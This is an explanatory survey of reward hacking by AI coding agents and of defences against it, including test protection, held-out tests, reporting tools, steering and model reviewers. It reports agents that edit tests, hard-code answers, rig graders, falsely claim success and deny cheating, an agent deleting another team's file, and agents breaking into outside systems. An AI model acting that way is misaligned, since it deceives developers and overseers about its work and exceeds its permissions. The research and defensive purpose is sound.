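When companies train coding models by reinforcement learning, they often grade the model's attempts with a test suite, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that passed. An attempt that passes by a trick gets the same reward as a genuine solution. On a hard task, where genuine solutions are rare, most of the rewarded attempts may be tricks.

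Hu and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They trained four small open-weight models on difficult contest problems, using a grader that three known tricks could fool. They used a stricter grader, which gave no rewards, to identify the genuine passes. All four models came to pass the first grader more often than the second, mostly through the tricks. In another version, the prompt described the tricks, and in some runs it also prohibited them. The prohibition delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. The researchers supplied knowledge of the tricks in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show how often commercial training has this effect.

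*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports the same problem in a vendor's own training. The team trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on real programming tasks with and without a monitor. The monitor checked the commands, network use and edits in each attempt for signs of a shortcut, such as searching for the pull request that fixed the bug, and lowered the reward when it found one. A reviewing agent regularly looked for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

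| Training | All passes | Passes with a detected shortcut | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 68.8% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| With the monitor | 61.1% | 0.6% | 60.5% |

The model trained without the monitor passes the tests more often, so anyone who looked only at test results would choose the wrong model. The figures for clean solutions may be too high, because the same monitor was used for both training and measurement, and a solution counts as clean if its shortcut isn't on the monitor's list. A detected shortcut also doesn't prove that the model couldn't have solved the task without it.

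Training might teach a model only particular tricks, which developers could block one at a time, or a general habit of doing what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) presents a test to tell these apart. If a model learns that its grader prefers one style of code and starts writing in that style, it may be trying to score well, or it may assume that users like the style too. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents in which the grader favored one thing and the users or developers wanted another. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run without safety training, and later versions sided more with the grader. This is evidence for a general habit, at least in that run. If commercial models have the same habit, they will still be inclined to exploit other loopholes after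 developers close one.

### Four ways to pass without doing the work

Suppose an agent must write a function that adds up an invoice, and the only test expects one particular invoice to come to $240.

| Behaviour | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Altering the test | Changes the expected total to whatever the function returns |
| Special-casing | Returns 240 for that invoice and leaves the function wrong for others |
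| Exploiting the grader | Leaves the function wrong and makes the test runner report a pass |
| Claiming success | Reports that the test passed when it failed or never ran |
| Honest work, weak test | Adds up the items correctly but forgets the tax, which the test invoice doesn't include |

Only the first four are reward hacking. An automated review of one Qwen model's training attempts found apparent overfitting to visible tests in 30% of them, tampering with the grading software in 8% and tampering with the tests' expected results in 4%.

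False claims of success do the most harm where a harness relies on the agent's report instead of running the test suite itself. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for running the tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

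On benchmarks, agents can also cheat by finding the published answer. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents on SWE-bench Verified that obtained information they would not have had in a realistic setting. In the Qwen Team's data, attempts that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. At work, though, a developer would usually be pleased that the agent had found an existing fix, so cheating rates that include this behaviour overstate the danger to ordinary projects. DebugML also used its transcript-searching tool, Meerkat, and reports finding widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

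### Weak tests and wrong tests

The agent that forgot the tax hasn't cheated, but the user still gets a wrong total. Weak tests may be a more common problem than cheating. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, had a model generate programming tasks, with tests, to train a small coding agent. They compared the requirements in each task description with the tests. Depending on the batch, only 28% to 38% of the requirements matched any test, so a program could pass while ignoring most of what the description asked for. These were synthetic tasks, and a mature project's tests may cover more. But the same thing could easily happen when a developer asks an agent to write both a feature and its tests.

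Other tests check for the wrong things. The Qwen Team built its tasks from real pull requests and automatically applied the fail-first rule to each test suite. Some suites that met the rule still checked behaviour unrelated to the request or required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake. Tasks the model never solved were much more likely to have such faults than tasks it usually solved. A developer whose agent keeps failing should therefore inspect the test before concluding the task is too hard.

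Weak tests need more cases, and wrong tests need correcting. Preventing the agent from editing the tests fixes neither problem, and leaving a wrong test uncorrected gives the agent a reason to cheat.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating directly by giving agents tests that contradict the task description. The tasks are short problems from LiveCodeBench and larger repairs from SWE-bench, and a model altered their tests. In the one-off version, a single expected answer is wrong, and in the conflicting version, the tests require both the right answer and a wrong one. Agents are told to follow the description and not to edit the tests, although they can edit them. An agent can therefore pass only by cheating, so the ideal score is zero.

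GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off version of the SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting version, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. When Claude models cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used special-casing, rigged comparisons and functions that gave different answers when called again.

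Letting agents submit several times, with feedback after each failure, raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. The retries that make a simple loop useful also give an agent more chances to cheat when it can't pass honestly.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) compared nine contest problems whose tests had real faults with nine whose tests were sound. Eight recent models cheated in 23.6% of runs on the faulty problems and in close to zero on the sound ones. Faulty tests therefore seem to be a major trigger, but they can't be the only one, since the Qwen Team found many shortcuts even in an environment it had already tried to secure.

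### How often current models cheat

Evaluators noticed the problem before anyone measured it systematically. Zhong and colleagues recount that in 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw o3 interfere with a program's clock to fool a scoring system. That October, METR (2025) released a collection of agent transcripts with 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking. METR selected the transcripts for their behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate how often reward hacking happens.

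The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It tested 20 models on ordinary agent tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. These are some of the results.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
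|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The spread shows that capable models don't inevitably cheat at high rates, and that the choice of model may matter as much as harness design.

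Gray Swan's percentages include behavior other than gaming tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space met the target by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a model will fake a repair. They also don't show that models have improved since ImpossibleBench, because the tasks are different. Even a low rate can matter at scale. At 0.8%, a team with 1,000 unattended runs a month would expect about eight cases, and wouldn't know which runs they were.

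Users also report this outside laboratories. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which a language model classified 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many runs went well.

### Telling the agent not to cheat

The easiest defence is an instruction, which sharply reduced cheating in one test. Zhong and colleagues compared short prompts with a stricter one on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. All of the prompts forbade editing the tests, but the stricter one also told the agent to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%.

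The effect was much smaller on realistic projects. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A developer who tested the prompt only on short problems would greatly overestimate its effect.

Longer instructions may reduce cheating more than short ones. Gomez found that one added sentence reduced cheating from 23.6% to 16.9%, while a written policy that named the prohibited behaviours reduced it to 9.7%. The policy increased the cost of a run by about 14%, apparently because the models deliberated more. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B a written list of principles against reward hacking, and its cheating rate on impossible LiveCodeBench problems fell from 27% to 2%.

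Meek and colleagues still expect instructions to become less effective in long sessions, where compaction may drop them or other agents may contradict them. A list of prohibited tricks may also miss tricks that nobody anticipated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) examines this second problem with a benchmark containing planted loopholes whose use software can detect automatically.

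### Protecting the tests and hiding some of them

Zhong and colleagues tested restoring the original test files before each check, as the nightly repair job does. This preserved performance on the original tasks and worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not prevent special-casing or rigged comparisons.

Restoring the tests takes almost no computing time, but it creates work when a test is wrong or the intended behaviour has changed, because the agent can't make a legitimate correction and somebody else must. Across the runs Gomez compared, with and without the policy and reporting tool, agents edited a test file 95 times, and the submitted solution was correct in 70 of those cases. Gomez counts all 95 as hacking. A reader who cares only about the finished program might disagree about those 70, but when an agent can change its own check,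 the developer can't tell them from the other 25.

The test runner and its settings need protection too. Hu and colleagues blocked the three tricks in their study by running the agent's function in a separate process and comparing the results outside it. This is easy for a function that returns a value but would take more work for a web application. The Qwen Team also removed later commits from the projects' histories, so that agents couldn't find the fix there, and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. After that, runs in which an agent tried to tamper with the grading software passed less often than average. This suggests the protection helped, though agents may have tampered more on tasks they were already failing.

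Hiding the tests is a stronger safeguard, because an agent can't special-case an example it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, successful cheating fell almost to zero. That was nearly inevitable, since an agent is unlikely to guess that a hidden test requires a wrong answer, so it doesn't show that the agents had become more honest. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original tasks, probably because the agents could no longer use the tests to find and fix their mistakes.

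A compromise is to show the agent most of the tests and hold out the rest. Gomez gave agents 70% and held out 30%. The agent uses the visible tests to repair its code, and the held-out tests check whether the program works on other cases. But if the harness reports held-out failures to the agent in detail after every attempt, the agent can fit its code to those tests too. A developer should therefore use the held-out tests to decide whether to accept the result, and replace any whose contents reach the agent. Held-out tests also take work to write, and they add little if they cover the same narrow cases as the visible ones.

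### Letting the agent report an impossible task

An agent told to keep working until every test passes may face a test it can't pass without cheating. Giving it another acceptable way to finish removes much of the reason to cheat. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

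Gomez studied this idea in more detail on the nine problems with faulty tests. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs per condition. The reporting tool let an agent describe a suspected fault to an independent authority.

| What the agent received | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
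| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never cheated. The other two were Gemini models, and most of their cheating consisted of editing test files. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated slightly more with either measure alone than with neither, so an average result may not apply to the model a developer uses.

The combination did not detectably reduce the share of problems solved, which was 50.6% without it and 52.5% with it, and the price per run barely changed. Of the 154 reports, all but one identified the real fault. Agents had often noticed a fault without mentioning it. Across all 1,800 runs, they raised a concern in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44%, but mentioned one in the submitted answer in only 12%.

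There are three reasons for caution. Gomez excluded six other models because they rarely cheated, so the starting rate of cheating is higher than is typical of current models. The prompt also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, which makes it hard to separate the tool's effect from that of the advice. Most importantly, agents had the tool only on problems that really were faulty, so the study can't show how often they would file false reports about sound tests, each of which would take up a person's time.

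The case for an exit is still strong, because the lack of one can have serious consequences. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation were given tasks that were impossible as configured, looked for ways around them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's analysis, which Gomez quotes, lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. In the nightly job, BLOCKED is that exit, but the prompt has to state that the agent may use it. BLOCKED can also cover a broken build machine.

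### Changing the model's internal activity

Meek and colleagues tried to suppress cheating inside the model. As a language model works, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers took transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on impossible tasks and compared these numbers in passages where the model moved towards a hack with those where it declined one. The difference gave them a direction associated with hacking. They then limited how far the model's state could move in that direction:

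```
new state = h - max(0, v·h - t) × v
```

Here *h* is the current state, *v* is the hacking direction, *v·h* measures how far the state lies in that direction, and *t* is a threshold. The formula removes any excess above the threshold and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The researchers also tried shifting every state by a fixed amount along a direction they had trained to make honest statements more likely and hacking statements less likely.

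The threshold method reduced cheating from 27% to 3% or less without a significant change in the share of ordinary problems solved. The best fixed shift reduced it to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the ordinary problems instead of 75%. But the written principles had already reduced cheating to 2%, so the extra benefit was small in this test. Meek and colleagues argue that the technique might help more in long sessions where instructions lose their effect, but they have not yet demonstrated this.

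Most developers also can't use this method, because it requires labelled examples of the model cheating and access to the model's internals, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't have. The transcripts took about three hours each to generate on a high-end chip. The evidence comes from one model and mainly one benchmark, and another language model supplied the labels.

### Cheats that spread from one agent to another

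The defences above treat each agent separately, but agents often build on others' code. Hu and colleagues showed coding agents a teammate's submissions that had passed by cheating on other tasks, then gave them a new problem. The teammate was a small open-weight model trained to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 52% of its submissions after three examples and in 85% after ten. Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%.

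GPT-5.5 was more likely to cheat after its first submission failed and it received the error report. It then cheated in 14.5% of cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten. A single-attempt test would have missed this. Tricks also spread through shared memory and written plans, including from cheating planners to coders that had seen no cheating code.

Hu and colleagues derive a condition for whether a rare trick will spread through a chain of agents:

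R = kθ / u

Each agent sees *k* passing submissions from the agent before it. θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them contains the trick, and *u* is its chance of solving the task when none do. The trick spreads if R = *k*θ/*u* is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose agents see five submissions and copy a single cheat 8% of the time. If they can solve 80% of the tasks honestly, R is 0.5 and the trick dies out. If they can solve only 20%, R is 2 and the trick spreads. The formula assumes that agents choose examples at random and never invent the trick themselves, but it explains why the trick spreads more easily on hard tasks. In some of the hard-task chains in the experiments, the code comments justifying the trick also became more persuasive as the code passed from agent to agent.

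Seeing a cheat rejected may not deter other agents from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work, 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. The habit carried over to new problems. Even with an empty record of others' work, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record.

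A loop that resets its context probably runs a similar risk, because a trick that one session commits becomes an example for the next. These experiments didn't test such a loop. In the nightly job, the harness should remove a rejected cheat from the code before the next attempt, and the notes should record the underlying problem but not the trick. In the study by Hu and colleagues, code review also let fewer cheats reach the final result, but reviewing agents rejected some genuine solutions. A model that grades its own work may also inflate the score.

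### Keep the deciding check out of the agent's reach

An agent can pass the tests with a program that doesn't do the task, or by tampering with the test runner. The harness should run the deciding check itself, using test files and settings that the agent can't change, and include some tests that the agent never sees. The agent also needs an explicit, acceptable way to report that it can't pass honestly. Instructions against cheating are worth including because they take little effort to add, but their effect varies too much between models and tasks for a developer to rely on them alone.

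An agent running in a loop without these protections can pass its checks without doing the task. In the morning, the developer finds a pull request with passing tests and has no reason to look further. This is a reason to read every change, since a reviewer would probably notice an edited test or a hard-coded answer, though a tired one may miss it.

It is still unclear how much protection a current model needs on ordinary projects. Most measurements come from impossible tasks, contest problems or training environments, where cheating is easier to provoke or detect. To settle the question, researchers would need to run long jobs on real codebases with a natural mix of sound, weak and faulty tests. They would compare protected tests alone with protected tests plus a reporting tool, held-out tests or both, and have people inspect a sample of the results. They would count false successes, false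 reports and the cost per accepted change. If protected tests and a reporting tool left almost no false successes, most teams could do without held-out tests. If agents kept finding unanticipated loopholes, held-out tests and human inspection would be worth their cost even with the models that cheat least.

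## Can a second model be trusted to check the first?

Tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to test, even when the agent can't see or edit them. Many developers therefore have a second agent read each change and either approve it or send it back. This is a maker-checker split, in which one agent, model or person produces the work and another approves it. Osmani calls it by far the most useful structural feature of a loop, because a model is "way too nice grading its own homework". But the checking model can misread code just as the model that wrote it did.

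### Four degrees of separation

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real patch to Django, a web framework for Python. Django has a filter that finds records with a missing value, and an agent had to make it accept only true or false. The agent added a test and a guard that looked correct, but the guard still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`. A developer could ask any of four checkers to look for the mistake.

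| Checker | What the separation removes | What could still hide the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The same session | Nothing | The conversation already treats the guard as correct |
| A fresh session of the same model | The shared conversation | The model may overlook the same quirk of Python again |
| A different model | Some of the shared blind spots | Both models may have the same gap, and both are only reading |
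| A checker that can run the software | Reliance on the maker's account | The checker may never try the number 1 |

A developer can combine these, for example by having a different model run the software in a fresh session. The second model in Claude Code's `/goal` command sees only the first model's conversation, so its check is less independent than it appears.

### What well-separated checkers still miss

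In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 Django patches written by various coding agents. All the patches had passed their benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The reviewers worked in fresh sessions and could run code. They saw the request and the patch but none of the coding agent's messages. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers.

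| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Even in the best setting, the reviewer accepted almost half of the wrong patches. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review before every push, so the result goes against their interest.

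The reviewers may be better than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the request may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. The request clearly requires it for only six, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of those. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, across all settings, the reviewer described the defect but either misjudged its importance or reasonably decided that the request didn't cover it.

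In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by starting from bugs that users had reported. They traced 174 bugs to the pull requests that introduced them and had AI reviewers examine those pull requests. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. People had missed the same bugs, since the projects had merged all of these pull requests. Newer models may do better. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers and not decide what to merge.

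### A judge that shares the writer's conversation

A model reviews its own code less accurately in the session where it wrote it than in a new one. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real bug reports and rate them for correctness. In a new conversation, the models rated a passing patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when they rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when they rated it in the same reply. Ratings given in the same session were higher, mostly for incorrect patches.

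Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect by itself. The bias came from where the patch appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the patch. More reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Reviewing the patch in a fresh session is therefore an easy improvement. Developers who test a self-reviewing agent only on other people's patches will probably overestimate how well it reviews its own.

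The distortion can grow when a judge's scores also guide the next revision. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used separate instances of one model, with different instructions, as author and judge. They started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay against a written rubric and gave feedback, and the author rewrote it. Three people then graded each version by the same rubric, and nobody graded two versions of the same essay.

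With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Another copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time without the revision history, gave scores that stayed close to the human ratings. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade these essays reasonably well, but not after it had followed their revision.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could each see. The judge's scores diverged from the human ratings when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and diverged further when they saw three rounds instead of one. When the roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The judge and the human graders agreed strongly only on grammar and punctuation, the least subjective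 part of the rubric.

Essay quality is more subjective than whether a program works, and GPT-4 already showed less of the problem than GPT-3.5. The experiment is most relevant to loops in which a judge scores something like design or code quality and the work is revised until the score is high enough. Khullar and colleagues confirm that shared context matters for code, but they tested single ratings, not repeated revision.

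*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a smaller effect in a test with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the material about as well in the session that had produced it as in a fresh one. A second review in the same session was significantly worse than a review in a fresh one.

### Why two models are not two independent votes

A fresh session of the same model still has the same preferences and gaps in knowledge. Earlier studies that Khullar and colleagues review found that models favour their own writing, possibly because it is familiar to them, and also favour the output of related models. Using another company's model helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models made more similar errors.

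Suppose a checker catches 60 of 100 faulty changes. A second checker also catches 60 of the 100, but its added value depends on how many of those the first one missed.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first checker | 40 | 40 |
| Of those, caught by the second | 24 | 12 |
| Missed by both | 16 | 28 |

In the correlated case, 48 of the second checker's 60 catches are changes that the first had already caught. A standard formula expresses the loss:

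effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *k* is the number of checkers and *r* is the average correlation between their errors (0 if independent, 1 if identical). In the example *r* is 0.5, so two checkers are worth about 1.3 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. The models were judging whether one sentence follows from another, not reviewing code.

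The Claude reviewers also made many of the same errors on code. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their errors had been independent, about 13 patches would have got past both, but 21 did. Some of this overlap may come from patches that were not really wrong. Letting either model reject a patch would have raised false alarms from two, with Opus alone, to between four and six.

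Song found more benefit in combining models from different companies. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The evidence is also weak because only a third of the material was code, nobody audited the program that matched findings to errors, and Song could not verify the records of the Claude reviews.

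Review by a different model can even make the work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models solved 116 programming-contest problems and reviewed the solutions. The reviewer could not run the code, and it returned either the original program or a corrected version. The following shares of programs passed hidden tests:

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
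|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's failing programs and broke 13 working ones. In the cases that Xiang and colleagues read, harmful reviews often replaced a sound solution, while helpful ones fixed a small flaw. Whether the checker is good enough at the task therefore matters more than whether it is a different model. Letting a checker object to a change is also safer than letting it rewrite the change.

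### Verdicts that change while the code stays the same

A judge also reacts to the text around the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models whether code samples were vulnerable and varied only the context: the stated author (a principal security engineer or a junior developer), the task (confirming that the code met security standards or looking for threats) and the reported earlier verdict (safe or vulnerable). Task wording had the largest average effect, at 33.2%, followed by the earlier verdict at 23.5% and the author at 18.4%.

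Alarming context made the models flag more code as vulnerable, both safe and unsafe, but did not make them better at telling the two apart. They often could not identify the real flaw in code they had just called vulnerable. An instruction to be sceptical could easily have the same effect, so a developer who adds one should count false alarms as well as real flaws found.

Asking a reviewing model for more detail can also make it more likely to reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and faulty versions of more than 700 short programs. The models rejected correct versions more often when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix than when they only answered yes or no. Jin and Chen's remedy is to run both the original code and the proposed fix against tests.

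An agent's description of its own change can combine several of these influences, since the agent may call the work routine and report that everything passes. None of these experiments directly measured the effect of such a description. Shen and colleagues withheld the writer's messages and plan a later study that adds a note from the patch's author. For now, the closest evidence is the effect of an earlier "safe" verdict, which is a good reason to keep the description away from the judge.

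### Giving the checker evidence it can test

A checking model's access to independent evidence may matter more than which company made the model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which several models voted on risky proposals. They approved 62.9% of the proposals when they all read the same evidence and 22.9% when they had independent sources.

Guo and colleagues had six older or smaller models review patches by GPT-5.4, and tested each one with different kinds of evidence. With organised but unchecked notes about what might be missing, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective patches but also rejected 62% of the good ones. With the results of the official tests, it classified all 122 patches correctly. This was almost inevitable, because the same tests had decided which patches were good, but it shows that a weak reviewer can use a decisive result. The smallest model misread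 a reported pass as a failure a few times, so a harness should act on clear test results directly instead of asking a model to interpret them.

Real projects rarely have such tests for a new change, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write them. They kept a test only if it failed on the code before the patch, and sent unresolved cases to a small model. This system caught 76% of the defective patches but also rejected 66% of the good ones. About 74% of all the patches were defective, compared with 82% of those that still failed a generated test and 70% of those that passed. Neither result therefore added much information, and a pass added less than a failure.

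### Whether a flawed checker is better than none

Supporters of a second agent can reply that an unreliable checker can still be worth having. Rajasekaran's tuned evaluator found serious faults that the builder had missed. Figures from Shen and colleagues also support this reply. Shen and colleagues estimate that 167 of every 1,000 Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. Opus at medium effort would stop about 88 of these and let 79 through, but would also reject about 48 good patches. The share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%, at a cost of about $95.

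That is about a dollar for each bad patch stopped, which is cheap if a rejection only leads to another review. The false alarm rate is uncertain, though, because it is estimated from two rejections among 35 correct patches. A reviewer also can add little when the agent already solves most tasks, as in the LoopSkill trial.

A judge that is useful for a single review can be a poor way to decide when the agent should stop, because the benefit shrinks if the agent keeps resubmitting until the judge approves. If each wrong patch has a 47% chance of approval and the verdicts are independent, an agent that submits three different wrong patches has an 85% chance of getting at least one approved.

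### Treat a judge's approval as an opinion

The harness should run a deterministic check where one exists and act on the result. A model judge is for questions that no test covers, such as whether a change ignores part of the request.

The judge should work in a fresh session with the request, the code and the test results that the harness produced. It should not see the agent's own account of the work or any earlier verdict. It should also be able to run the software and support each objection with an example. In the reviews that Shen and colleagues collected, 216 of 232 rejections included an example, such as an input and the output it produced. The harness can rerun the example and somebody can check it against the request, but an approval gives them nothing similar to verify.

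Before relying on a judge, a developer should test it on a mix of planted defects and correct changes, for instance by putting back bugs the team has already fixed. The developer should count both catches and false alarms, and repeat the test when the model or prompt changes. A judge that writes useful comments still needs this test, as Gemini Code Assist shows. The defects should come from different parts of the project, since several in one place may not be independent evidence. *We Fixed the Scorer First* withdrew its planted-defect result after correcting statistically for clustered defects.

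The record should keep opinions separate from measurements. The nightly job could report "test suite passed; model reviewer found no fault", but not "verified".

Ignoring these rules leads to two failures. The first is self-approval, where an agent accepts its own mistake because it wrote and judged the code in the same conversation. The second is treating a model's opinion as a test. If a pull request is marked "verified" only because a second model did not object, a developer may skip the reading that would have caught the fault.

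Researchers still need to establish whether a different company's model is worth using when an equally good reviewer from the same company is available. They would have to compare the two on changes to real projects that have already passed the tests, with equal spending, and both with and without the ability to run the software. People would inspect a sample of the changes each reviewer accepted and rejected. If the other company's model missed clearly fewer faults without raising more false alarms, it would be worth paying for. If running the software made most of the difference, developers should spend the money on better tools for the reviewer.

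## When should a loop stop trying?

An agent that keeps submitting different wrong patches will eventually get one accepted by any check that sometimes passes wrong work, such as an unreliable judge or a weak test suite. A limit on attempts therefore affects how far a developer can trust the results as well as how much they cost.

### What each end state means

Each of the five end states calls for a different response.

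| End state | What the harness knows | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The deciding check passed | Open a pull request |
| Nothing to do | The check ran and passed before any work began | Nothing |
| Blocked | Only a person can remove the obstacle | Ask for specific help |
| Stalled | Recent attempts made no measurable progress | Change the task, the information or the check |
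| Out of budget | The loop reached a limit | Decide whether more attempts are worth paying for |

More money may help a job that was still making progress when its budget ran out. A stalled job needs a change, such as a smaller task or a corrected test. A result of "nothing to do" requires evidence, because an agent that never started also leaves no changes.

Running out of budget must never count as success, because it shows only how much the loop spent. Some harnesses still submit whatever work exists at that point. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) mentions SWE-agent, a research harness that submits its existing edits when a run exceeds its dollar limit. This is harmless on a benchmark, which tests every submission afterwards, but in the nightly repair job it would open a pull request for code that had just failed its tests. The harness should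 save the work and label it as unfinished.

A harness also has to distinguish bad work from a broken check. Suppose the check stops because it can't read a file. If the agent wrote that file, the agent should fix it and try again. If the file belongs to the check, further attempts are useless and the loop should end as blocked. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, have the loop's author declare in advance which files the agent may write, so the harness can tell the two cases apart. Before they adopted this rule, 24 checks in their catalogue ended the run over faulty files the agent could have repaired.

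### What retrying does when the check is imperfect

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *p*, correct work always passes the check, and wrong work passes with probability *f*. An attempt then has three possible results.

- It is right and passes, with probability p.
- It is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
- It is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).

The loop accepts the first attempt that passes. After a failure, it simply faces the same three probabilities again, so the number of attempts doesn't affect the mix of right and wrong work among those that pass:

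share of accepted work that is right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the check passes 10% of wrong work (f = 0.1), 71% of accepted work is correct for a task where each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct (p = 0.2), but only 17% is correct for a harder task with p = 0.02. Extra attempts make the loop more likely to accept something, but they don't improve either figure. A single attempt passes with probability s = p + (1 − p)f, so the chance that the loop accepts something within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

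| Task and cap | Ends with right work | Ends with wrong work | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
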